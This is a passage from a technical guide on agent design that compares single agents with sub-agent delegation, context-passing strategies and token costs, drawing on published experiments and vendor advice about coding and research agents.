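| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents raised scores by 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect token use more than actual spending. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task. Two runs of the same set-up on one task differed by about seven points on average, so a developer who tries a single agent and a team once each cannot tell which is better. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. When the sub-agents used the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored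 lower than a single agent and still cost more.

Delegation saved time on NL2Repo, where runs averaged 19 minutes with sub-agents and 27 without. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules written in parallel pass early. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so testing has to wait until the orchestrator has connected the parts. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on ProgramBench took about 40 minutes with or without sub-agents.

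**Checking the work.** Sub-agents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked for the cause there. Single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even when many hidden tests still failed. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4 alone, and sub-agents added 8.8 points at almost four times the cost. Without sub-agents, a short instruction to try out the original program first added 6.7 points at 1.5 times the cost. The median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol already checked its work for longer, and it gained 2.8 points from sub-agents and none from the instruction.

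**Starting afresh.** A sub-agent also begins with an empty conversation, which may help after hours of work on the same code. To separate this effect from delegation, the researchers took the code that a single agent had written in 8 to 12 hours on each of three hard tasks and continued from it in three ways. One agent resumed its old conversation. Another lost its conversation every three hours and continued from the files. In the third, a new orchestrator took over the code with a team of sub-agents.

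The agent with cleared conversations was ahead of the resumed agent after the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks, each with two models), but by the end it was clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes and made almost no progress. The fresh agent read the notes and the manual, tested a wider range of options and soon passed 10 to 20 more tests.

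The new team improved the code sooner than either. But when the researchers compared scores at the fresh single agent's total cost, the team matched it with GPT-5.6 Sol and trailed it by about 1.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. So at equal cost, a fresh context alone helped a single agent about as much as sub-agents did. The fresh agent also didn't need a brief from an orchestrator, because the files contained what it needed.

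One exception was delta, a tool for displaying differences between files. On this task, GPT-5.6 Sol with sub-agents from the start stayed ahead of every single-agent version at equal cost. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team spread its code over 22 files. Lyu and colleagues suggest that dividing the code into modules helped, but each set-up was run only once.

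In a smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, sub-agents raised the average on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7 to 95.5 at about three times the cost. Almost all of the gain came from three hard tasks, which improved by 13 to 19 points each. Sub-agents brought no gain on ten NL2Repo tasks.

### Folding sub-agents back into one loop

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to move many of their sub-agents back into the main agent's loop. The candidates are planners, routers that classify requests, and specialists in one subject area. Large organisations often give each team its own sub-agent, so the system mirrors the organisation chart. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialists, which made it slower and its tone inconsistent.

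The suggested replacement is a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads into its context when it needs them. A skill can contain the same expertise as a specialist's prompt, but the agent using it already has the whole conversation in its context, so no handoff is needed.

In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) give the example of an online shopper returning an item, who may need an agent that knows the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue. With one sub-agent per subject, either several sub-agents need access to the same data or one must hand the work to another partway through. Each handoff can use several times as many tokens and add seconds of waiting. They report that single agents with skills consistently gave better results than sub-agents in several companies' systems, often at lower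 cost, but they give no scores. This is weaker evidence than the published experiments, though it comes from systems that real customers use.

Anthropic recommends keeping sub-agents under any of three conditions:

- A single agent gets measurably worse because its context has become too full.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, in fresh context windows that the system can discard afterwards.
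- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

This fits the company's 2025 results, because web research often meets the first two conditions and a shopping conversation usually meets neither. The first condition also requires a measurement, since a long history alone is not a reason to delegate.

### Leaving the choice to the model

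Many products let the orchestrator decide when to start a sub-agent, and models differ in how often they start one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of files under prompts that neither required nor forbade delegation. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 generally read more of the files when it delegated, but because it chose when to delegate, the difference may be due to the task rather than delegation.

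A model's willingness to delegate is also a weak indicator of how well it divides the work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent sets up a server that runs an AI model, scored in dollars of income per GPU-hour. When sub-agents were optional, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. When the researchers required at least five delegated tasks, Opus 5.5's result rose from $7.31 to $10.32, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the GPU work for itself and used 28% of its tool calls for coordination. It completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

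A further problem with optional delegation is that a model has to identify gaps in its own knowledge. When delegation was optional in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, orchestrators answered 21% of the items from memory. One gave 2021 as the publication year of a 2018 novel, but when it had to delegate, its sub-agent found the right year.

Developers can give the orchestrator explicit rules for when to delegate and how many sub-agents to use. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. The company then added guidelines to the orchestrator's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than 10 only for complex research.

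### A decision procedure

A sensible default is to keep the work in one agent and delegate a subtask only when there is a specific reason to. Four questions can help identify such a reason.

**1. Can the sub-agent finish without asking for anything?** The subtask should have a clear end, and the orchestrator should be able to state everything it depends on. Anthropic's examples include tracing how an existing service handles logins and finding a shared function for formatting dates. It also matters whether the orchestrator can continue in the meantime. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's delegation rules, under which the orchestrator keeps urgent work if its next step depends on the result. That rule is meant to save time, but delegating can be worth the wait if the subtask would fill the orchestrator's context with useless material.

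**2. How much of its reading can the orchestrator discard?** Delegation helps most when a subtask involves a lot of reading and has a short answer. In research agents, according to *SearchSwarm* (2026), raw search results take up context space that the orchestrator needs for planning and checking, which only it can do. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* suggests delegating subtasks that produce more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task. In its example, a support agent needs 50 to 100 tokens from an order history of more than 2,000.

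This threshold is low if the aim is to save money. In the simulated login session, the sub-agent kept 5,600 tokens out of the orchestrator's history but needed 3,700 tokens of standing setup. Shazal and Koen put the price of rereading text from the prompt cache at a tenth of normal, so each later turn saves the equivalent of 560 full-price tokens. The savings cover the extra 4,200 tokens (3,700 for setup and 500 for the exchange) after about eight turns, ignoring the sub-agent's own rereading and the higher price of output tokens. Near the end of a session, the orchestrator might as well read the files itself.

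**3. Does the subtask involve decisions that other parts must follow?** If so, it should stay with the agent that makes those decisions, since agents working in parallel can make conflicting decisions. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. In an experiment with separate agents for planning, programming, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

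Even a division into clear modules can leave out something that some modules need. When Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild an interpreter for the programming language Lua, each of nine libraries had its own sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core program's record of active function calls, but no agent provided it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed.

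Independent checking is an exception. A sub-agent that runs a test suite needs the program and the criteria for success, but not the reasons behind the code.

**4. Is the expected improvement worth the cost?** Anthropic puts the cost of multi-agent systems at 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent for equivalent tasks. If V is the value of a complete result, Δs the expected gain in the score as a fraction of 1, and Δc the extra cost, delegation pays when:

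Δs × V > Δc

This assumes that a partly working program is worth a proportional share of a complete program's value. For GPT-5.6 Sol on random ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the score by 0.012 (Δs) and the cost by $12.63 (Δc), so delegating is worthwhile only if a complete program is worth more than about $1,050. On the hard tasks, they raised the score by 0.088 and the cost by about $16.50, so the threshold is about $190.

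But delegation should be compared with the best alternative, and a single agent with better instructions is often a strong one. The instruction to try out the original program added 0.067 for about $3. Sub-agents added only another 0.021 for a further $13.50, so they would pay off only if the program were worth more than about $640. A fresh session is another alternative when a long one stops making progress. If speed is valuable in itself, the time saved counts too. On NL2Repo, sub-agents saved about seven minutes per run.

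The procedure gives a different answer for each part of the login session. Research into session timeouts suits a sub-agent if the user has more work planned, because it involves a lot of reading and has a short answer. The orchestrator should do the repair itself, because its context includes the failed earlier repair and the requirement that the old login page keep working. A sub-agent can run the full test suite afterwards if the output is long. If the output is three lines, the orchestrator should run the tests itself.

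## Passing nothing, everything or a selection

When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it can send the instruction alone, add its full history, or add a selection from that history. Two experiments compare these options directly, and their results seem to conflict. A selection did best when sub-agents worked on parts of a research question, and the full record did best when one agent took over another's unfinished code.

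### The comparison in AOrchestra

Ruan and colleagues ran AOrchestra three times, each time on 50 GAIA tasks, and changed only the context field. Sub-agents received the instruction alone, the instruction plus the orchestrator's full context, or the instruction plus material that the orchestrator had selected and shortened. The sub-agents' model, tools and system prompt stayed the same. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, and level 3 is the hardest. The table gives the percentages from the February 2026 version of the paper, with recalculated figures in brackets and in the last column.

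| Context passed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reported average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 89.47 (17 of 19) | 81.48 (22 of 27) | 75.00 (3 of 4) | 86 | 84 (42 of 50) |
| Full history | 94.74 (18 of 19) | 77.78 (21 of 27) | 75.00 (3 of 4) | 84 | 84 (42 of 50) |
| Selection | 100.00 (19 of 19) | 88.89 (24 of 27) | 75.00 (3 of 4) | 96 | 92 (46 of 50) |

The reported averages don't match the other columns. The percentages are only possible if the 50 tasks are split into groups of 19, 27 and 4, which gives totals of 42, 42 and 46 correct answers. An average of 96% would require 48 correct answers, but the selection condition had three wrong answers at level 2 and one at level 3.

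After the correction, passing everything and passing nothing tie at 42 solved tasks, four fewer than passing a selection. That lead is weak evidence that the selection is better. Even if the selection solved the same 42 tasks as one of the other options plus four more, two equally good options would produce a 4–0 split, in either direction, one time in eight.

Ruan and colleagues' explanation of the result is consistent with the previous sections. They say that sub-agents without context lacked details from earlier steps, while those with the full context had to work around irrelevant material. Both explanations are plausible, but the table doesn't show how often either problem caused a wrong answer.

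The three conditions were probably more alike in this set-up than they would be elsewhere. The orchestrator wrote each instruction with its whole history in context, so even an "instruction only" sub-agent could receive a name or a date from an earlier step. The full history was also unusually clean. AOrchestra's orchestrator receives only reports, and a separate model reviews and summarises each sub-agent's work. The history therefore consisted mostly of earlier briefs and summaries, whereas a fork of a long coding session would include thousands of lines of raw tool output.

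The 50 tasks were also fairly easy. Every condition scored at least 84% on them, while no version of AOrchestra scored above 80% on the full set of 165 GAIA tasks. That left few tasks on which the choice of context could matter.

### Taking over unfinished code

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied a different kind of transfer, in which one coding agent stops partway and another continues. They used 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the difficulty tiers between 15 minutes and four hours. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, started each task, and the researchers froze the code at up to three moments:

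- after the agent's first edit to the program
- after the first test result that followed an edit
- after the first edit that followed a failed test

Every task reached the first two moments and 31 reached the third, which gives 181 interruption points. A second agent then continued from the frozen code, with the original problem report and one of four views of the earlier work. With files only, it had the changed code but no record of how it was written. The raw trace added the log of the first agent's commands, edits, results and messages. Summary notes replaced the log with a free-form summary. Structured notes used fixed fields instead, such as the changed files, the latest test command and its result, the remaining doubts and a recommended next step. A program filled in some of these fields from the log, and the first agent's model wrote the other fields and the free-form summaries.

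The second agent was the same Qwen model, Google's Gemma 4 31B or Mistral's Devstral Small 2, which has 24 billion parameters. There was one run per combination, for a total of 2,172. In the table, "tokens read" is the median total per run, in millions, counting text again each time the model rereads it.

| Second agent | Measure | Files only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
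| Qwen | Solved, % | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen | Tokens read | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | Solved, % | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemma | Tokens read | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Devstral | Solved, % | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| Devstral | Tokens read | 3.94 | 1.66 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Every model had its highest solved rate with the raw trace, 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points above files alone. Qwen solved 11 more tasks, Gemma 12 more and Devstral 27 more. With the better kind of notes, the gains over files alone were 9 tasks for Qwen, 3 for Gemma and 19 for Devstral. The gains from notes for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

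Notes cut the tokens read by 42% to 63%, compared with 50% to 59% for the trace, and needed a much shorter opening prompt, with a median length of about 10,000 characters instead of 87,000. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes, which requires reading the log at least once, so the real saving from notes is somewhat smaller.

The shortest opening prompt, which gave the agent only the files, led to the most reading. The agent inspected the files again and repeated tests to work out what its predecessor had done, extra work that KC and Budathoki call handoff debt. Qwen's median run had 99 events (actions and tool results) with files alone, 53 with summary notes and 41 with the trace. In a larger check, all three models took turns as the first agent, and in all nine pairings the second agent needed fewer events with the trace than with files alone.

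At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the bug, so the second only had to recognise this and leave the code alone. Much of the benefit of notes came from these points. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with summary notes than with files only, and 13 of that net gain came from code that was already correct. At the 110 points where the repair was still incomplete, summary notes raised Devstral's total only from 15 to 18, while the trace raised it to 27. Gemma solved 19 of these with files only, 26 with the trace, and 17 or 18 with notes. When the second agent still had a repair to finish, notes therefore lost more of the trace's benefit than the overall averages suggest.

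When the agent was interrupted after its first edit, no record raised Qwen's solved rate by more than 2.7 points. When it was interrupted after an edit that followed a failed test, the gains were 9.7 to 12.9 points for Qwen and 16.1 to 19.4 for Devstral, though each of these figures covers only 31 tasks. The frozen code contains the edit, but it doesn't show which test failed or why the agent changed its approach. History is most useful when it contains results that the sub-agent can't see in the files.

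In individual runs, each format failed on a task where another succeeded. Only the agent with the raw trace fixed one bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator, and only the agent with structured notes fixed another. Those notes described the fault, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its partial fix. On a task from the testing tool pytest, the structured notes left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. The agent that received them failed, while the agents with the trace or the summary succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may have played a part. KC and Budathoki also saw agents follow a predecessor's mistaken theory, even though every prompt told them to check such claims against the code.

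### Why the two results differ

The second agent in a takeover has the same goal as the first, so almost everything in the log is about its own task. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it rules out a repair. A sub-agent that handles one step of a GAIA question needs the few findings that step depends on, and much of the rest of the history is about other steps.

The break-even calculation leads to the same conclusion. In a takeover, little of the history is irrelevant, so accuracy with the full history (F) is already close to accuracy with a complete brief (B). Even a perfect selection would barely improve accuracy, and one that omits needed information would lower it. When most of the history is irrelevant, F is further below B, so a selection can have some gaps and still give better accuracy than the full history.

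AOrchestra's orchestrator chose context for a subtask it had just defined, while the notes in the takeover experiment had to serve whatever the second agent might do next. Choosing what to keep is easier when the next step is known, as it is when an orchestrator delegates a bounded subtask.

The length of the history also matters. Assuming four characters per token, the median trace opened with about 22,000 tokens, and nine in ten opened with fewer than about 38,000. Newer models usually read that much text with little loss. KC and Budathoki consider it impractical to pass the entire log in longer work. Their experiment is good evidence for passing a short history to an agent that continues the same work, but it can't show whether a history of several hundred thousand tokens would also help.

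### Fresh starts and forks in current products

Current coding agents offer a fresh start, a full copy of the history, or both. To pass a selection, the orchestrator usually has to write it into the sub-agent's instruction.

According to Anthropic, a fresh sub-agent in Claude Code starts without the conversation, the tool results, the skills the orchestrator has loaded, the user's chosen output style, or auto memory (the notes Claude Code keeps from earlier sessions). A developer can list skills in the sub-agent's definition, and Claude Code then loads their full text at the start. The developer can also switch off most of the project's standing instructions for a sub-agent, but the orchestrator then has to repeat any rule that still matters, such as one to ignore a particular folder.

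A fork copies its parent's system prompt, tools and model along with the message history. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh sub-agent would need too much background, or when a user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point. A user can start a fork with a command, and by default Claude can also start one without being asked.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that this default can undermine a review. When a user asks Claude to check some work, the check may come from a copy of the conversation that produced the work. Soldani recommends defining a reviewer in advance and mentioning it by name with an @ sign, which makes Claude Code run that sub-agent with a fresh context. Even this reviewer is not fully independent, since it normally reads the same project instructions and runs on the same model.

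Claude Code can also resume a finished sub-agent, which keeps its own history, including its tool calls and their results. If the user in the login session asked a follow-up question about session timeouts, the orchestrator could send it to the sub-agent that did the research. That sub-agent would still have the relevant files in its context, so the orchestrator would not need to write a second full brief.

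OpenAI gives the orchestrator finer control in a beta version of its developer interface. When the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, the fork_turns parameter sets how much of the history to pass on. Codex seems to use the same parameter. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who had Codex examine its own source code reported that the default is "all", which copies the retained conversation but filters out material such as the model's reasoning. Another post lists "none" and a small number of recent turns as alternatives. This is the users' reading of the code, and OpenAI may have changed the default since.

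The thread began with a complaint about usage. One user had run 360 sub-agents overnight from an old, long session on one machine, and 352 from a new session on another. The first machine used 2.6 times as much of its allowance. The user said the set-ups were otherwise equal, but this wasn't a controlled test.

Passing only the last few turns selects context by age, which is a poor substitute for relevance. In the login session, a sub-agent given only the last five turns would receive every line of the latest test output but would probably not know that the old login page has to keep working.

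Other products differ mainly in their defaults. Sub-agents in Deep Agents, a toolkit from LangChain, start fresh unless the developer selects fork mode. In Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code, the orchestrator creates a fork whenever it starts a sub-agent without naming a type, as Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* explains. A developer who switches products could therefore go from passing nothing to passing everything without noticing, so it is safer to set the option explicitly.

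A fork's copy of the history needs one small fix because it ends with the orchestrator's request to start a sub-agent, which has no result yet. Deep Agents removes that request and turns its task description into a user message. Qwen Code keeps the request, adds placeholder results and puts each fork's own instruction after them. Several forks then share identical text up to their last message, so they can all use the parent's prompt cache.

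### What a full copy costs

A prompt cache makes a fork much cheaper than its length suggests, but rereading the copied history still costs money on every turn. Suppose a sub-agent needs 30 turns, and the orchestrator can either fork a 120,000-token history or write a 3,000-token brief. A fresh sub-agent given the brief starts with about 6,700 tokens, because it also has about 3,700 tokens of standing setup, as in the simulated login session.

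Using Shazal and Koen's figure, text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. A fork finds its opening text in the cache from the first turn. A fresh sub-agent pays the full price once and a tenth after that. If P is the length of the opening text and N is the number of turns, the cost in full-price tokens is:

Fork: 0.1 × P × N

Fresh start: P × (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1))

The text that the sub-agent adds while it works costs the same either way, so the comparison can ignore it. A fresh sub-agent may also have to rediscover information, such as the contents of files the orchestrator has already read. The table adds an assumed amount of rediscovered text to P, as if the sub-agent had it from the first turn, which slightly overstates its cost.

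| Option | Turns | Opening text | Rediscovered text | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, history still in the cache | 30 | 120,000 | 0 | 360,000 |
| Fork, cache has expired | 30 | 120,000 | 0 | 468,000 |
| Brief with nothing missing | 30 | 6,700 | 0 | 26,130 |
| Brief with some rediscovery | 35 | 6,700 | 20,000 | 117,480 |
| Poor brief | 60 | 6,700 | 40,000 | 322,230 |

At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, the fork costs $1.80, and the brief with some rediscovery costs $0.59. The orchestrator also has to write the brief. If that takes 3,000 output tokens, and output costs five times as much as input, it adds $0.075, so the brief is still cheaper than the fork.

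The poor brief loses almost the whole advantage because each extra turn processes everything in the window again. Doubling the number of turns is plausible, since Qwen's files-only runs had nearly twice as many events as its runs with notes. A brief that leaves out a test result to save 500 tokens can easily add more tokens than it saves.

The number of turns also affects the choice. Over 30 turns, the fresh sub-agent would have to reread about 86,000 tokens before it cost as much as the fork, assuming the rereading took no extra turns. The break-even point falls to about 36,000 tokens over five turns and 5,300 for a single turn. A fork therefore suits a short job that draws on a large part of the history. This agrees with Anthropic's advice that a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent when both need the same context.

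Early in a session, a fork costs only slightly more than a fresh sub-agent. The login session had reached about 19,700 tokens by the time the agent had fixed the bug. Thirty turns in a fork of it would cost about 59,000 full-price tokens, while a fresh sub-agent that started from a 3,000-token brief and reread all four files would cost about 53,000. At that size, the orchestrator can choose on quality alone. After several hours of work, the same fork may cost many times as much, and each parallel fork adds the full amount again.

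These savings depend on the fork having the same system prompt and tool definitions as its parent, which lets it reuse the stored text. If the orchestrator gives the sub-agent fewer tools or a cheaper model, the model has to process the opening text again at full price. Choosing all four settings for each sub-agent therefore loses most of the discount that makes forks affordable.

### A reviewer and an adviser

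Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made opposite choices about sharing context in two uses of a second agent. In 2025, the company's Walden Yan advised developers to share as much context as possible between agents. In *Multi-Agents*, an article from April, Yan (2026) still stresses careful control of context but reports that one kind of agent works best with no shared context.

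That agent reviews code, and even when Devin wrote the code, it finds two bugs per proposed change on average. About 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. The reviewer starts with the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs. Yan gives two reasons for withholding the history. First, the reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question a choice that the first agent took for granted, including an unsafe request from the user. Second, the reviewer's context is short, while the first agent may have been working for hours.

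Yan gives no scores for reviewers with and without the history, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The bug count shows that a second look is useful, but a reviewer with the full history might have found many of the same bugs.

A reviewer without the history will also raise objections that the history would settle. In the login example, it might recommend deleting the old login page as unused code because it doesn't know that the user wants to keep it. Cognition's coding agent therefore filters the reviewer's findings using the user's instructions and earlier decisions, which it has in its context. Yan considers this step essential because without it the two agents can get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody asked for.

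Cognition let a smaller, cheaper model consult a stronger one as an adviser when a task became difficult. If the smaller model chose what to pass on, the stronger one might not have enough information to give good advice. Yan reports that passing a copy of the full context is a reasonable solution for today's models. Asking the stronger model broad questions, such as what to do next, also worked better than asking narrow ones.

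If the smaller model has overlooked the cause of a failure, its summary will probably leave the cause out too. An orchestrator that writes a brief has the same problem. With the full copy of the history, the adviser can notice what the smaller model left out of its question.

A full copy contains only what the first agent has seen, so if that agent never opened an important file, the adviser won't have its contents. Yan recommends that the adviser tell the first agent to read the file and ask again, because models otherwise tend to guess.

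The arrangement had mixed results. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak as the first agent, because it was bad at choosing when to consult the adviser and which questions to send. Pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength worked well on difficult cases, though Yan again gives no figures. Unlike an ordinary fork, the adviser can't use the first model's prompt cache, so it reads a 120,000-token history at full price, even though it may need only one turn to answer.

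### Which option suits which task

The best choice depends on how much of the history is relevant to the subtask, whether the orchestrator can identify the relevant parts, and whether the sub-agent should continue the earlier reasoning or question it. The table applies these criteria to common cases. Only the second and third rows are based on direct comparisons of accuracy.

| Task | Option to try first | Basis |
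|---|---|---|
| Search for a file or a simple fact | Instruction, with any known names or paths | Little of the history is relevant |
| Bounded subtask that builds on earlier findings | Selection | A lead of four tasks in 50, which could be chance |
| Take over unfinished work with a short history | Full history | Best solved rate with all three models at 181 interruption points |
| Take over unfinished work with a very long history | Detailed notes, including test commands and results | Large savings in the same experiment, but the longest histories remain untested |
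| Short job that needs much of the history | Fork | Cost calculation, if the history is still in the cache |
| Try several approaches from one starting point | Forks early in a session, briefs later | Anthropic's advice and the cost calculation |
| Many parallel subtasks late in a long session | Selection | Cost calculation and one user's report of 2.6 times the usage |
| Review finished code | The change alone, with findings filtered afterwards | Cognition's experience, without comparative scores |
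| Advise an agent that is stuck | Full history | Cognition's experience, without comparative scores |

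## Writing the instruction and selecting the context

When a subtask builds on earlier findings, the orchestrator has to choose which of them to include in the brief. In Claude Code, Claude writes the brief even if the user picks the sub-agent by name, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains.

Anthropic's research system at first let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The instruction left out the period, the industry and the division of work, so each sub-agent had to guess. Anthropic concluded that every sub-agent needs four things:

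- an objective
- an output format
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear limits on the task

These mostly concern the instruction. A sub-agent that continues from earlier findings also needs context, which Ruan and colleagues cover in their published prompts for AOrchestra's orchestrator. The seven steps below combine both with advice from other developers. Most of the advice comes from experience or single runs, and none of these sources measured what each step adds on its own.

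### The instruction

**1. The instruction should state the objective and the test for success.** AOrchestra's prompt for GAIA instructs the orchestrator to write a specific, actionable subtask, such as extracting the second word from the abstract of a particular paper. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct other agents, lists subtasks too broad for one sub-agent as a common failure. Soldani gives "fix everything" as an example of what never to delegate.

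The sub-agent uses the test for success to judge when it has finished. On Terminal-Bench, AOrchestra's orchestrator has to check the work against every requirement in the task, including unusual cases. For example, if the task mentions a keyboard interrupt, the orchestrator checks whether the sub-agent tested one. If it didn't, the orchestrator delegates again, and the next sub-agent has to repeat the installation in a fresh container. Putting these checks in the first brief can avoid that extra round.

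**2. The sub-agent needs to know what to leave alone and when to stop.** UT Austin's lecture *Sequential subagents* gives an example brief for finding out why a course schedule is out of date. The sub-agent may search two folders but may not edit files or redesign the build system. It stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

Sub-agents that work in parallel also need separate parts of the work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates a mathematical theory into computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator gives each sub-agent one set of files to edit and another to read, and no two parallel sub-agents get the same file to edit. The system does not enforce these assignments, so it relies on the sub-agents to follow the brief.

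Without a stopping rule, Anthropic's early agents sometimes kept working after they had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. A limit works best if the sub-agent can track it. AOrchestra shows each sub-agent how many steps remain. On Terminal-Bench, a sub-agent loses its work if it runs out of steps before reporting.

An orchestrator can also give too much direction. Cognition lets one Devin agent manage others on large projects, and Yan reports that these managers tend to be overly prescriptive, which backfires when they do not know the code well. Yan attributes this to training on small delegated tasks but gives no figures. In the login example, an orchestrator that has read only `auth.ts` might order a change there when the fault is in `tokens.ts`. The brief should therefore specify the result and the limits strictly, but leave the method open unless the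 user requires a particular one or the orchestrator has read the relevant code.

**3. Specify the output format.** The sub-agent's report goes into the orchestrator's history, so the brief should ask for only what the orchestrator needs to act on the result and check it. In Anthropic's example, a sub-agent that runs tests reports only the failing tests with their error messages. The UT Austin lecture asks a research agent for at most five claims, each with a web address and the exact supporting passage.

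### The context

**4. The orchestrator should list the facts, decisions and failed attempts that the work depends on.** Yan reports that managing agents also wrongly assume that their sub-agents share their state. The orchestrator may therefore leave out something that is obvious from its own history.

AOrchestra's prompts use labels to guard against this. On Terminal-Bench, the context field lists steps to repeat and approaches to avoid. If an earlier sub-agent wrongly reported that it had finished, the field also names the requirement that sub-agent missed. The SWE-bench prompt uses similar labels for the current problem, the completed work and the remaining work.

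The run about the zodiac figures shows what such a selection looks like in practice. The orchestrator wrote nine briefs before it answered, and these are the main contents of the context field in five of them:

| Brief | Context |
|---|---|
| 1 | The zodiac animal of 2015, the likely title of the exhibition, and the existence of a famous set of twelve figures |
| 2 | The title and dates, catalogue numbers to try, other numbers to avoid, and a warning that sleeves often hide the hands |
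| 3 | The title and dates, and the set's material, dynasty and catalogue numbers |
| 6 | The exhibition, dynasty and catalogue numbers, and a finding that the snake's hands seem to be hidden |
| 9 | The material and dynasty, the snake's hidden hands, and a request to check whether 11 is the right count |

Each of the nine context fields is at most 70 words long. The warning about the wrong catalogue numbers appears only in the second brief, because later sub-agents had the right ones.

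Telling a sub-agent about a failed attempt is more useful if the context includes the reason it failed. In the proof-writing system, the orchestrator can attach a list of statements known to be false, with a counterexample for each that the sub-agent can check itself.

**5. The brief should copy binding requirements word for word.** The user asked how many of the twelve animals "have a hand visible". In the first brief, the orchestrator added its own definition, which excluded animal paws and hooves. The fifth brief counted paws that clearly acted as hands. By the seventh, the orchestrator was excluding paws again, and its reasoning attributed this definition to the user's question. It then had a sub-agent check whether the monkey, dog and pig had paws that would disqualify them.

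The sub-agents in this run could at least compare the brief with the original question. AOrchestra's SWE-bench prompt for sub-agents has no field for the original bug report, so the orchestrator has to copy any requirements from the report into the brief. A model can also weaken requirements when it summarises them, which is another reason to quote them.

**6. The brief should include file paths or links to the sources.** Before writing the seventh brief, the orchestrator quoted in its reasoning a description in which the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves and each of the other eleven figures holds an object. It put neither the quotation nor a link to the description in the brief. In the eighth and ninth briefs, it asked new sub-agents to search for a museum description that settled this point.

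The orchestrator called the text "a commonly found description", and the published record does not show whether the text came from a sub-agent's report or the model's memory. With a link, the next sub-agent could have checked it immediately. The run cost $3.06, while the same models averaged $0.79 per GAIA task.

If the orchestrator has no specific source to recommend, it can describe what makes a source good. Testers at Anthropic noticed that early research agents chose websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

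**7. A brief should mark what is verified and what is a guess.** In the second brief, the orchestrator described the figures as "likely" from the Tang dynasty and "possibly" listed under certain catalogue numbers. The numbers were right but the dynasty was wrong. Because the brief presented both as guesses, the sub-agent had reason to check them.

Later briefs were less careful. The sixth brief presented the snake's hidden hands as something that earlier analysis "suggested", the seventh as a fact, and the eighth as a suggestion again. The exhibition's end date changed from August 2015 in the third brief to January 2016 in the fourth. The sub-agents' full reports are unpublished, so new evidence may explain some of these changes, but the briefs do not mention any. The changes did no harm here, but a false detail can misdirect a search, as when Stojanovska and colleagues saw an orchestrator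 ask for a film although the title belonged to a book.

A short note on where each claim came from is enough for the sub-agent to give "the test run shows three failures" more weight than "the old token probably expires too early."

### Copying, summarising or pointing

The orchestrator can copy material into the brief, summarise it, or give a path or link. Suppose the sub-agent may need `auth.ts`, which is 2,400 tokens long in Anthropic's simulated login session. The table gives costs in full-price input tokens. As in the comparison of forks and briefs, output costs five times as much as full-price input, and cached text costs a tenth as much.

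| Method | Cost of writing | Cost to the sub-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
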